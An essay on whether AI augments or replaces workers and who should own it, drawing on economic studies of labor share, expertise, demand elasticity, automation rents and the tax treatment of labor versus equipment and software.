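# AI that extends workers or replaces them, and the case for AI as a public good

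## Two separate questions: what AI does to work, and who owns it

Economists call it automation when artificial intelligence (AI) takes over something a person used to do, as a driverless taxi does. They call it augmentation when AI helps a person do more, as a good search tool helps a patent examiner compare a new invention with thousands of old ones. Developers and employers have some choice between the two, and some economists want governments to push them toward augmentation. Who should own AI is a separate question. A few companies own the strongest systems, and various proposals would put some of the computers, data, finished models, or company shares into public or common ownership.

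People who want AI to extend workers often favor public ownership too, since both ideas appeal to those who worry about wage earners. But a government can own AI that puts people out of work, and a private firm can sell AI that raises its users' wages.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

A task is a unit of work that a person or a machine could do, and a job is a bundle of tasks. A radiologist reads mammograms, but also comforts anxious patients and plans care with other doctors. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, notes that O*NET, a database of occupations, lists twenty-six tasks for radiologists besides reading mammograms. A machine that reads the images better than any doctor would therefore take over only one of the job's tasks. In earlier work with Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock, Brynjolfsson examined 950 occupations and found many in which machine learning could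 do some of the tasks, but none in which it could do them all. That study predates the AI systems of the past few years, so the last finding may well be out of date. Counting tasks is still useful because it draws attention to which tasks move to the machine and what the remaining ones are worth.

What a task is worth depends largely on the know-how it takes, or expertise, and on how many people have it. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, compare school crossing guards with air traffic controllers. Both stop people from colliding. Crossing guards typically earn around $40,000 a year in the United States and controllers about $145,000, and the main reason is that almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in one to three days, while a controller needs two to four years of college-level classes and then thousands of hours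 of apprenticeship. It follows that a machine can cut someone's pay without taking the job away. It only has to do the part that few other people could do. (Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five types by their effect on expertise, and they count only one type as reliably good for workers.)

### How a model is made and run

Most of the AI now entering workplaces consists of models, which are very large mathematical formulas with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A developer starts with data such as text, images, computer code and recordings. During training, computers feed this data to the model in pieces, measure how far its output is from the correct one (for a language model, the next fragment of text), and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times, and later rounds of training reward the model for useful answers.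 All of this takes compute, meaning specialized chips and the data centers and electricity needed to run them.

Once training ends, anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable machines can run the model. Running it to get an answer is called inference, and each answer uses additional compute. A company can keep the weights secret and charge for answers, or publish the weights for others to download, which makes it an open-weight model.

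Workers often supply the data used to train AI. At Schneider Electric, an electrical services company, engineers with graduate degrees used to go through factories' sensor readings and help requests by hand and write maintenance reports. The company built an assistant for engineers and electricians and trained it on those reports, and the assistant now drafts new ones.

### Why wage earners care about the labor share

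The labor share is the part of income that goes to wages and other pay. The rest goes to owners of capital, which includes shares, buildings, machines, and increasingly the chips and weights just described. A household that owns little or no capital gets nearly all its income from pay.

In the United States, the labor share of national income fell from 58 to 52 percent between 1981 and 2016, according to Acemoglu and colleagues, and in manufacturing it fell from 74 to 46 percent. If labor had kept its 58 percent share, wages in 2016 would have been about 11.5 percent higher on the same total income (58 / 52 ≈ 1.115). Capital is distributed far more unequally than wages, so each point that moves from pay to capital also widens the gap between the richest households and everyone else.

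Automation lowers the labor share of the industry that automates, because machines do some of the work people did there. Acemoglu and colleagues think it also explains much of the decline in the national labor share, though trade and other things changed over the same decades, so the association doesn't cleanly measure automation's effect. The labor share can also rise as automation spreads. It rose in the United States during the first eight decades of the twentieth century, while factories were automating heavily, and it is higher in rich countries, which use the most machinery, than in poor ones. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the new kinds of skilled work that appeared alongside the machines.

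Wages also depend on bargaining power, or how much a worker can demand before the employer prefers an alternative. A machine can weaken that power even if it is never used. *The Turing Transformation* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023) shows this in a small model. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a skilled worker makes goods worth $100 an hour and could earn $60 an hour elsewhere, so their pay can be anywhere between $60 and $100. Then a machine comes on the market that does the skilled part of the job, though not as well. An untrained worker using it, who also costs $60, makes goods worth $84 after the cost of the machine. The firm could now make $24 an hour without the skilled worker, so it will pay that worker no more than $76. The skilled worker keeps the job, because switching would waste $16 of output an hour, but may take a large pay cut.

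Brynjolfsson extends this argument from the firm to society. People who are needed for production can insist on a share of what they produce, and that is partly why they have a say in politics. Brynjolfsson concedes that a fully automated economy could still spread its income widely, but argues that the recipients would struggle to resist if those who control the technology later changed the terms. This may be too pessimistic, since retired people no longer produce anything for an employer, yet in many democracies they defend their pensions very well by voting. It is hard to say whether that would hold if most people were in their position. The worry about losing political power is one reason why questions about how machines are designed so quickly become questions about who owns them.

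### Machines as partners and machines as equals

The hope that computers would work with people is almost as old as the computer industry. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported that he had logged his working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He admitted that this was a sample of one. Based on the log, he proposed a division of labor in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and the computer would do the routine work in between. He contrasted this with some large control systems of the day, whose designers had aimed at full automation and fallen short, leaving human operators who were "there more to help than to be helped."

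Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary, because machines would one day outdo the human brain at most of what it does. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military importance before 1980. That left perhaps five years to build the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500."

Two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, gave the idea its name and a fuller theory. He defined augmentation as increasing a person's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems, including some that had seemed insoluble. In his example, an architect designs a building on a hillside using a screen about three feet across. A computer "clerk" draws the views, looks up catalog data and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between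 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart saw the computer as one part of a system in which people extend their abilities through physical artifacts, language, methods of work, and training. He expected a new artifact to do little unless the other three changed with it.

Licklider and Engelbart wanted people to think better, and pay was not their subject. Before machines did clerical work, human assistants did it in many offices. Licklider himself spent hours telling an assistant how to plot his graphs. A tool that extends the architect may therefore replace the clerk. Agrawal and colleagues build their case on this overlap and on the reverse effect, in which a machine that takes over a rare skill can open a job to many people who lacked it. They conclude that policymakers should focus more on what happens to workers and less on whether engineers set out to imitate people.

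Imitation had been a goal from early on. Alan Turing (1950), in the paper that proposed testing a machine by whether its conversation could pass for a person's, hoped that machines would eventually "compete with men in all purely intellectual fields." Turing was interested in whether machines could think. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson later considered the economic side. In a remark Brynjolfsson quotes, he said that real human-level AI would necessarily mean that machines could do most of the tasks people perform for pay. Nilsson proposed replacing Turing's test with an "employment test," which programs would pass if they had at least the potential to automate economically important jobs completely, according to *What is AGI?* (2013), a post from the AI research institute MIRI. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, similarly defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), the goal named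 in its charter, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work."

Much of the industry's effort now goes toward that goal. As of December 2026 a few companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the strongest models and do not release the weights, while the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind. The leading models can work as agents, carrying out long chains of steps without a person prompting each one. In February 2026 Acemoglu and colleagues doubted that AGI was anywhere near and argued that AI's mistakes made it better suited to assisting workers than to replacing them. That argument now looks weakest in software, where the leading models often finish tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more.

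### Four combinations

The design question is whether an AI system replaces workers in their tasks or extends what they can do. The ownership question is whether private parties own the system or a government or community holds it in common. Either design can go with either form of ownership, so there are four combinations.

| | Replaces workers | Extends workers |
|---|---|---|
| Privately held | Robotaxis, which do without the driver | A bulldozer, whose operator earns more than a laborer with a shovel |
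| Commonly held | The US Postal Service's address-reading machines | The US patent office's AI search tool |

All four are possible in principle. How common each is, and how workers fare in it, are matters of evidence that comes later.

Private companies such as Waymo run robotaxis. Acemoglu and colleagues expect these cars to be safer and more convenient for riders in the long run, but think they may eliminate ride-hailing drivers' jobs.

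The bulldozer is the only entry that involves no AI, and it is included because its link to pay is easy to see. Brynjolfsson observes that an employer will pay much more for a worker whose strength a bulldozer multiplies. Bulldozers also replaced laborers with shovels, so the entry might fit in another column too. Acemoglu and colleagues, citing work by Chen and co-authors, describe an AI example from food delivery in China, where couriers have to phone customers to get into locked buildings. Couriers with impaired hearing completed fewer orders and got worse reviews than others with similar experience. In 2024 one delivery platform added a voice chatbot to its app that speaks the courier's typed words aloud and turns the customer's reply into text. The gap in reviews closed, and these couriers went on to outperform their hearing colleagues. More completed orders should mean more pay, but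 the results they describe concern reviews and performance, not pay.

The Postal Service shows that public ownership does not by itself protect jobs. In the 1990s its machines could read fewer than half of the addresses on the mail, so it opened 55 centers where clerks typed in the rest from images. The letter carriers' union, NALC, puts the peak at about 32,000 clerks. Machines now read about 99 percent of addresses, and USPS (2024) counted one remaining center, with a little over 730 employees. Some of the loss is due to people sending far fewer handwritten letters. But the plan from the start was to phase the work out as the technology improved, as the manager of an Arizona center explained in USPS's *Technology Enhancements Prompt Postal Service to Close Glendale Remote Encoding Center* (2009). A private carrier with the same volume of mail would have had much the same reason to replace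 the clerks. Public ownership did change who kept the savings, which went to a public service rather than to shareholders.

To decide whether an invention is new, examiners at the United States Patent and Trademark Office search for similar earlier inventions. They used to search by exact terms and could spend a whole day sifting thousands of documents for one application. A tool called More Like This suggests documents similar in substance to one the examiner has marked as relevant, even if the wording differs. By June 2024, almost 80 percent of examiners had used at least one of the office's AI search features. Acemoglu and colleagues call the tool pro-worker only tentatively. If examiners use the time they save for deeper comparisons, their judgment becomes worth more, but if they just do the same work faster, the office may need fewer of them.

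The word "held" can also mean several things. The patent office decides how its examiners use More Like This, but a private contractor, Accenture Federal Services, developed it with the office. A common holder can be a government agency, a community that manages a resource under its own rules, or citizens who own shares through a public fund. None of these forms of ownership is what economists mean by a public good, which is something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that people can't practically be kept from using. Different parties may also own an AI system's chips, data and weights, so a government that buys a data center does not acquire a model, and a company that gives away its weights may still control the machines most people run them on.

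## What it means for AI to extend a worker's abilities

A tool augments a worker if the worker keeps the task but can do more of it or do it better, whatever happens to their pay. A faster wire stripper augments an electrician whether the extra speed leads to a raise or to fewer hours of work.

Writers on AI and work also use "augmentation" in other ways, and their figures depend on the definition. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) classifies 78.7 percent of 3,364 recorded patterns of AI use as augmentation, because the person goes back and forth with the AI or learns from it, and the remaining 21.3 percent as automation, because the person hands over the whole task. These figures measure how people converse with AI. A translator who polishes a machine's draft would fall under augmentation even if the client now paid half the old fee, so the figures are weak evidence that AI mostly enhances work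 and seldom replaces it.

A workshop white paper, *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026), uses a much stricter definition, under which AI augments work only if the gains last, people keep meaningful control, someone is accountable for errors, and workers can still learn and move up.

Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology pro-worker if it makes "human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities." Under this definition, the worker has to be able to do more, and the market has to pay more for what the worker knows. At the launch event, Autor framed the question as whether a technology makes expertise "more useful, rather than less necessary," according to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026).

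### Five types of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate their five types mostly with examples from electrical work, and stress that most real tools mix several types.

| Type | Example | Output per hour | Value of expertise | Labor share | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | Electric cable stripper instead of a hand tool | Up | Up or down | About the same | Ambiguous |
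| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Up | Up or down | About the same | Ambiguous |
| Automating | Robot that installs cable | Up | Down | Down | No |
| Expertise-leveling | Blood oximeter | Up | Up for newcomers, often down for incumbents | Up or down | Ambiguous |
| New task-creating | Ethernet, fiber optics, occupancy sensors | Up | Up | Up | Yes |

The electric cable stripper is labor-augmenting because it makes the worker better at a task, and the lighter model is capital-augmenting because it makes the machine better. Both have much the same economic effects. People and machines keep the tasks they had, so the labor share barely changes. Pay can rise or fall, because faster work makes installation cheaper, and installers earn less if the price falls faster than output rises. This all applies to narrow improvements. If machines got better at everything at once, they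 would start to take over people's tasks, and the effect would be closer to automation.

A robot that installs cable replaces electricians at that task. Demand may rise sharply as installation gets cheaper, but robots will do the extra work, and what electricians know about laying cable loses its market value whatever job they take next. They lose more if the skill was hard to acquire, and little if anyone could learn it in a few hours. In a comparison that Acemoglu and colleagues take from the economist Anna Salomons, Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them typing, but resisted AI, which might write the scripts in their place, and went on a long strike in 2023.

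Expertise-leveling tools let less expert people do what only experts could do before. Measuring the oxygen in a patient's blood used to take someone to draw the blood, a lab technician to analyze it, and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. Now a medical technician with a pulse oximeter can do the same task quickly and alone. The technician becomes more valuable, and the others become less valuable unless they can turn to harder work, as a doctor might turn to more complicated cases.

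New task-creating technologies add work that nobody did before. Electricians, for example, came to plan, install and maintain Ethernet and fiber-optic cable, and heating and lighting that respond to whether a room is occupied. These systems were complicated, and at first hardly anyone knew how to work on them. Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish new tasks like these from simply having more work. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery. Warehouse picking was arguably a new job, but plenty of people could learn it quickly, and the pay was low. Data science also barely existed as an occupation twenty years ago, but the 246,000 data scientists in the United States had median earnings of $113,000 in 2024.

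Acemoglu and colleagues call only this last type "unambiguously" pro-worker, meaning that it creates only winners. A new task takes no work from anyone, adds to the share of tasks that people do, and rewards knowledge that is still scarce. But a technology that creates new tasks can also automate old ones. The computer networks that gave electricians new cable to install also did away with a lot of filing. Also, the people who gain from new tasks are often not those whom automation hurt. Since 1980, automation in the United States has mostly removed factory and clerical work, while much of the new work has been professional, technical and managerial. People in new kinds of work also tend to be younger and better educated than other workers, according to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, a summary of a 2026 paper by Autor and three co-authors.

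*Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that the pro-worker test is a bad one because most useful inventions fail it. It argues that even a tractor would fail, although much of the rise in living standards has come from doing old work with less labor. It adds that about 66 percent of American workers who lost a job they had held for at least three years were working again when the government surveyed them, and that most of those in full-time jobs earned at least as much as before. The other third were not working, though some had presumably retired. Acemoglu and colleagues write that technologies outside the pro-worker category may be perfectly desirable and just involve trade-offs for workers. But if nearly everything involves trade-offs, the pro-worker label does little to help anyone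 choose among tools.

### Three tools for an aircraft mechanic

To show how much design matters, Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The United States had 161,000 of these mechanics in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. Full certification requires vocational training and federal exams.

With the Aviation Maintenance Automator, looking after a plane is meant to take no more skill than "any kid with a screwdriver" has. Cameras, microphones and heat sensors on a hard hat show the AI what the worker sees, and the worker follows its directions until robots are dexterous enough to take over. Airlines might hire more people at first, but they would have no reason to keep paying for skills they no longer needed. Pilots and cabin crew still benefit because they spend less time grounded. Until the robots arrive, the Automator is also an expertise-leveling tool, since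 it lets people who would otherwise have had worse-paid jobs work on aircraft.

The AMT Assistant, named for the mechanics' official job title, needs a trained user. The mechanic uploads diagnostic data, photographs and notes, and the AI suggests tests and repairs, fills in the paperwork, and creates realistic practice cases. It gives experienced mechanics new work, because they can take on rare faults that used to be beyond them. It also has a leveling effect, because novices can take on jobs that used to go to their seniors, who may not like the competition.

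AMT Liftoff trains aircraft mechanics to service spacecraft, first in simulation and then with live help on the job. Acemoglu and colleagues call it unequivocally pro-worker because, by assumption, almost nobody does that work yet, so the newcomers displace no one. In a trade full of veterans, the same program would be expertise-leveling. They acknowledge that a Liftoff II might one day annoy the people Liftoff trained, but say this worries them less. They may be right not to worry, but a tool's type can change with the labor market even if the tool stays the same.

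### Who directs whom

Two real apps illustrate a similar point about control. Empowerment Companion is a collaboration between a start-up and a social enterprise in the Pacific Northwest that employs people with disabilities. It reads a cleaner's work orders and prompts them through each task, repeating the prompts if necessary. It can recommend a product for a stubborn grease stain and play a video of the technique. It then uses a camera to check the result against the contract and sends the cleaner back if something is missing. Amazon uses the other app, Amazon Flex, to hire, monitor and dismiss some of its delivery drivers.

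Acemoglu and colleagues guess that Companion and Flex differ little as technology. They count Companion as potentially pro-worker and Flex as not, because Companion's makers want cleaners to become more independent, whereas Flex appears to be meant for central monitoring and control. They can't say which design works better, or whether employers will decide that using Companion the way Amazon uses Flex would be more profitable. Companion already checks the floor by camera, so to use it that way an employer would only have to keep the results and act on them.

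The white paper's requirement of meaningful human control separates these apps, while the five types don't, since they concern which tasks people do and what their knowledge is worth. The requirement also makes ownership matter more directly than it does elsewhere in the question of design, because whoever runs such a system can change how it treats workers long after its designers have gone. A worker cooperative would have less reason than a cleaning contractor to turn Companion into Flex, but a city government with a tight budget might have about as much reason as the contractor.

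### How helping a worker can cut jobs

Suppose a tool doubles what a worker produces per hour, and the worker still does the whole job. Whether the trade then needs more workers or fewer depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. At an elasticity of 1.5, a 1 percent cut in price raises sales by about 1.5 percent.

Each unit now takes half as much labor. If labor is the only cost, the wage stays fixed, and competition leads firms to pass the whole saving on to customers, the price halves. Sales then grow by a factor of 2^e, where e is the price elasticity of demand. Since each unit takes half the hours, total hours change by a factor of 2^e / 2, or 2^(e − 1).

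- If e is 0.5, hours change by a factor of 2^(−0.5), or about 0.71. Nearly three in ten hours of work disappear.
- If e is 1, hours stay the same.
- If e is 1.5, hours change by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.41.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), the economist James Bessen derives the general rule that when output per hour rises by 1 percent, employment in the industry changes by e − 1 percent. The example uses a doubling for convenience, but most experiments in real workplaces find gains of 15 to 30 percent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At the same two elasticities, a gain of 25 percent would multiply hours by 0.89 or 1.12.

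The effect on hours depends on labor's share of the cost. If labor is half the cost and materials are the rest, doubling output per hour cuts the price by a quarter instead of a half. Even at a demand elasticity of 1.5, sales then grow by only about 54 percent, and hours fall by 23 percent.

The assumption of a fixed wage fits workers who can easily find similar pay elsewhere. Workers who are tied to their trade may keep their hours and see their pay change instead. If they all double their output, the price has to drop until customers buy twice as much. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, the price has to drop to a quarter of what it was, so an hour's work brings in half of what it used to. If the elasticity is 1.5, the price drops to 63 percent of what it was, and an hour's work brings in 26 percent more. This is why the cable stripper's effect on pay is ambiguous.

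An industry can also pass from one case to the other. During the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but people bought a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so the mills needed more workers. Bessen argues that people value a first set of clothes highly and will buy draperies only when cloth is cheap. While cloth was expensive, each drop in price led to many new uses. Later, most of those needs were met, and further drops did little to increase demand. American mills that wove broad fabrics employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though foreign competition also played a part. For AI, it would help to know which services people would buy much more of if the price fell. Legal advice could be one, since many people go without a lawyer because of the cost.

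An elasticity of 1 is the dividing line only while every unit of output still needs a person. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates AI systems that compete with people for jobs and end up doing about a third of the work. In that simulation, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points at an elasticity of 1.5 and by 0.3 points at an elasticity of 8.

### Can a tool spread expertise and raise its price?

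The economist Joshua Gans, a co-author of *The Turing Transformation*, published a critique of the pro-worker paper in 2026. He begins with Autor's own view that expertise earns a high wage because few people have it. A tool that expands what workers can do makes the ability more common. The definition therefore requires a technology to both spread a skill and raise the wage it earns, which Gans sees as a paradox.

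Gans's main example is education, which levels expertise. When few people could read and write, those who could did very well. Then schools taught everyone, and the skill was no longer rare. By the logic of the five types, the effect of schooling on workers is ambiguous at best. But Gans doesn't recall anyone calling universal education bad for workers, and he doubts that Acemoglu and colleagues believe it is.

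Separating the price of a skill from what its owner earns resolves part of the paradox. In the example above, workers who double their output at a demand elasticity of 1.5 sell each unit for 37 percent less but earn 26 percent more an hour. A tool can therefore do both things the definition requires if demand is elastic enough, so the definition isn't contradictory. But whether a tool meets it then depends more on how customers respond to lower prices than on the tool itself.

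Another reply is that there is no fixed amount of expertise to master. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) call the contrary belief the "lump of expertise fallacy." New tasks require knowledge that nobody has yet, so unlike a leveling tool, they make expertise scarcer. The MIT Stone Center reports that people in new kinds of work earn more than similar people in existing occupations, and that the premium is four times larger if the new work comes from technology. But the premium shrinks as more people learn the skills, as Gans would expect. Even the purest pro-worker technology raises the value of expertise only until schools and training programs teach the new skills widely.

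Acemoglu and colleagues could defend calling education "ambiguous", since teaching everyone to read did hurt scribes. They don't want to hold leveling back, and even recommend looser licensing so that nurse practitioners can do more of what doctors do. But they count something as pro-worker only if no worker loses, so education doesn't qualify. Most people would take "pro-worker" to mean that workers as a whole gain, as they clearly do from education. Gans is right that the label blurs these two meanings.

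Gans also doubts that anyone can judge a tool's effect on workers in advance. Acemoglu and colleagues are helping to develop an AI aid that would use short quizzes to find out what each student is struggling with, then suggest groups and lesson plans to the teacher. They expect it to make teaching more sophisticated, and think schools might want to hire more teachers. Gans hopes so too, but notes that it might let more people teach effectively, which would make it a leveling tool. Acemoglu and colleagues also expect the assistant that Schneider Electric's engineers use to raise demand for those engineers, but they have no wage data for it. Gans would rather start by asking what the market fails to price, as economists do with pollution.

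### One worker's automation, another's opportunity

*The Turing Transformation*, published three years before the pro-worker paper, challenges the distinction between automation and augmentation. London taxi drivers usually spend three to four years memorizing the city's streets for a test called the Knowledge. Phones now give anyone the same directions for free, and taxi drivers' wages have fallen. This clearly automated the drivers' skill, and it also opened the occupation to millions of people who could drive but didn't know the way.

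Made-up numbers can illustrate Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's model of this. Suppose a job has a specialized task and an ordinary one. One specialist does both and earns $100 a day, while two other workers can't do the specialized task and earn $60 each elsewhere. Then an AI takes over the specialized task. Anyone can now spend the whole day on the ordinary task and make goods worth $120, after some losses from splitting the job. The AI costs $30 per worker, so if firms compete for workers, all three earn $90. The specialist loses $10, the other two gain $30 each, and total pay rises from $220 to $270, even though nobody designed the AI to help workers and it creates no new tasks. If every worker had been a specialist, adopting the same AI would have cut everyone's pay.

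Personal computers and the internet are clear examples of augmentation, because they let people do things that no person could do alone. Yet they mostly raised the pay of educated workers who were already doing well, and computers reduced the number of middle-paying jobs.

Acemoglu and colleagues grant that far more people have joined ride-hailing platforms than drove taxis before, but they decline to call the technology pro-worker because it turned taxi drivers' knowledge into a commodity. American taxi drivers and chauffeurs earned 67 percent of the economy-wide average in 2000 and 55 percent in 2018. The two groups of economists agree on most of the facts here but differ over whether to judge a technology by workers' combined gains or by whether any workers lose.

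Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, offer the best evidence on which tasks matter. They tracked 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018 and scored each task by the vocabulary in its official description, assuming that rare, field-specific words are a sign of specialized knowledge. Wages tended to fall and employment to grow in occupations that lost their expert tasks, while the opposite tended to happen in occupations that lost their inexpert ones. For example, software took over accounting clerks' basic bookkeeping and left them the problem-solving. Their inflation-adjusted hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17, and their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks lost the skilled part of the job, such as tracking stock and working out prices, and kept the counting and shelving. Their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, while their number grew from 538,000 to 1.48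 million.

This supports the view that automating a rare skill opens a job to others, but it doesn't show that the newcomers were better off, which depends on what they would have earned elsewhere. Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible reason for the drop in accounting clerks, which is that customers may have had all the bookkeeping they wanted.

Automation can help the worker whose task it takes over. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents can spend the time on strategy. Gans calls this the focus mechanism in *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026). If quality depends on attention, workers do their remaining tasks better when they have fewer of them. But automation may also leave less legal work to do, and so fewer lawyers.

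In all these cases, people gain only while part of the work is still left for them to do. For a brief period in chess, a person and a computer together could beat either alone, but then computers improved until the person no longer helped. Autor and Thompson suspect that the same may be happening in customer service, and it may soon happen to ride-hailing drivers.

The gains also depend on how much competition the AI's seller faces. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb leave open whether the owners of AI will have enough market power to keep the benefits for themselves. In the example, a seller with no competitors could raise the price of the AI from $30 to $60 a day. All three workers would then earn $60. The two newcomers would earn the same as before the AI, and the specialist would earn $40 less.

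## Why firms and developers may favor replacement

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson think that developers put too much of their effort into automating tasks, and that without a push from the government, companies mostly don't buy tools that make workers more productive, even though such tools should also make money for employers. They concede that their evidence is anecdotal and that no authoritative estimates exist. Even a good estimate of how much automation there is wouldn't show that there is too much. To show that, an economist has to find a market failure, which here means a cost of replacing workers that the company doesn't bear, or a benefit of extending them that it doesn't receive. Economists have proposed several such failures, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

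### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson uses the term "Turing Trap" for the danger that people no longer needed for production will lose their bargaining power and be unable to win it back. His argument draws on a theory of ownership by the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore, in which bargaining power comes from controlling something essential to production. A skilled worker's knowledge can be essential, and an employer can pay to use it but can't buy it, because it stays in the worker's head. Once a company has recorded that knowledge in software, the company owns it and can copy or sell it. This can happen with AI assistants as well as robots, if the company trains the assistants on its best employees' work.

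Brynjolfsson also argues that extending people creates more total value than replacing them. If an inventor in Greece 3,500 years ago had automated all the work of the time, such as herding sheep, weaving tunics and repairing carts, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure. But their health and living standards would still have been far below ours, because clay pots have limited value even when they are free. Most of the gains since then have come from new goods and services, and about 60 percent of people now work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940.

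The example shows that new products matter more than cheaper versions of old ones, but people won't necessarily do the new work, since an AI system might make the new products too. Automating the old work also freed people to do new work, because few could become pilots or nurses while growing food took nearly everyone's time. If extending workers creates more value, companies should be able to profit from it.

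Brynjolfsson replies that replacement is easier to manage. A company can swap a machine into one step of an existing process and compare the costs before and after, while a new way of working requires reorganizing the business. Robot cashiers would have saved a bookstore a little money, but Amazon changed how people find and buy books. The example also supports the other side, since Amazon was a private company that found the more valuable use on its own.

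Training is a clearer case of market failure. Brynjolfsson reports that for each dollar a company spends on machine learning, it may need to spend nine dollars on its employees' skills and ways of working. Employees can take their new skills to a competitor, so the company pays the whole cost of training and gets only part of the benefit. This discourages investment in tools that need a skilled user more than investment in tools that need no user.

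### Replacing workers who earn rents

Some workers earn a rent, meaning pay above what they could get in their next-best job. A union contract or a licensing rule may keep their pay high, or the employer may pay extra so they have something to lose if they slack off. Extra pay for danger or for a scarce skill isn't a rent.

Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour and could earn $20 elsewhere, and a machine can do the same work for $25 an hour. The company saves $5 an hour by buying the machine, but the worker loses $10 an hour by moving to the other job. Together they are $5 an hour worse off, because the machine costs $25 an hour and frees up a worker who produces only $20 worth of goods an hour in the new job.

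This waste occurs only if the machine costs between $20 and $30. If it cost $15, the company would save $15, the worker would still lose $10, and the economy as a whole would gain $5. So as machines get cheaper, wasteful automation can become useful. A public employer paying the same wage would also save $5 with a $25 machine. It would choose differently only if it counted the worker's loss as well as its own budget.

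The example also assumes that the two sides can't make a deal. The worker would rather stay for $24 than leave for $20, and the company would rather pay $24 than $25, so if they agreed on $24, the company wouldn't buy the machine. The skilled worker in the first example from *The Turing Transformation* kept the job by taking a pay cut like this. But a national union contract may prohibit a single company from cutting pay, and a worker who is paid extra to encourage hard work may work less hard without it.

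Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, looked for this pattern in US data from 1980 to 2016 by comparing demographic groups whose work was more and less exposed to automation. Within the exposed groups, the biggest losses were between the 70th and 95th percentiles of pay, as one would expect if machines had taken the best jobs open to those groups. Exposed groups had also moved out of high-rent jobs more than other groups had. Acemoglu and Restrepo identified these jobs by signs such as how much the industry pays similar workers compared with other industries, how much people lose after a layoff, and how rarely they quit.

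The jobs lost to automation had paid, on average, about 35 percent more than the workers could earn elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 52 percent of the growth in wage inequality between groups to automation, and about a fifth of that to the loss of this extra pay, or rent. They estimate that automation's cost savings raised productivity by 3 percent over the whole period, but that the waste from targeting high-rent jobs canceled 60 to 90 percent of this gain, leaving 0.3 to 1.3 percent. Because productivity still rose, these estimates are stronger evidence that companies automated the wrong jobs than that automation as a whole did harm.

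Rents can't be observed directly, and an industry that seems to pay them may just hire abler people who would earn well anywhere. The layoff measure is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares the same people's earnings before and after a layoff. The model also treats rents as fixed, although workers who expect to be replaced by a machine may accept lower pay. The data end in 2016, so they mostly reflect robots and office software. AI can now do some of the work of licensed professionals, many of whom earn rents, but the license that raises their pay often also stops employers from replacing them.

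*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes another cost that falls outside the company: replaced workers buy less, which reduces sales at other companies too. Suppose that replacing a worker saves a company $20 a day, but the worker then spends $35 a day less on the industry's products, and that, for simplicity, every dollar of lost sales is a dollar of lost profit. If ten similar companies share the market, the one that replaced the worker loses only $3.50 in sales and gains $16.50 overall, while the industry as a whole loses $15. More competition makes this worse, because each company bears a smaller share of the loss. In one illustrative case with very many companies, they automate at twice the rate they would choose together. The argument holds only if the lost spending isn't replaced. If the worker soon finds a similar job, or the company's owners spend the savings, sales recover, perhaps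 in other industries.

### Taxes on workers and machines

Brynjolfsson compares two companies that each use AI to make a billion dollars in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. Both may pay the same corporate tax, but only the first generates payroll taxes and income taxes on its workers' pay. These taxes raise the amount the company must spend to give a worker a certain take-home pay.

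*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates how much more heavily the US taxes labor than equipment and software. It adds the 15.3 percent payroll tax to an average income tax of about 10 percent, then adjusts for benefits such as health insurance, which workers value at less than they cost. The resulting effective tax on labor is 25.5 percent, or 33.5 percent counting the government support people lose when they take a job. The rate on equipment and software fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to about 10 percent in the 2010s and about 5 percent after the 2017 tax law. About half of the decline came from rules that let companies deduct the cost of a machine from taxable profit sooner.

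Since then the rates have gone up and down again. The 2017 law let companies deduct the full cost of equipment and software at once, but from 2023 this allowance shrank each year, to 40 percent in 2025. The 2025 reconciliation act, also called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, restored the full deduction permanently. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) gives rates for corporate investment with a typical mix of borrowed money and shareholders' money:

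| Investment | 2025, before the act | After the act |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| Packaged software | 20.2% | 1.8% |
| Custom software | 13.3% | 1.8% |
| Research and development | −28.5% | −47.2% |
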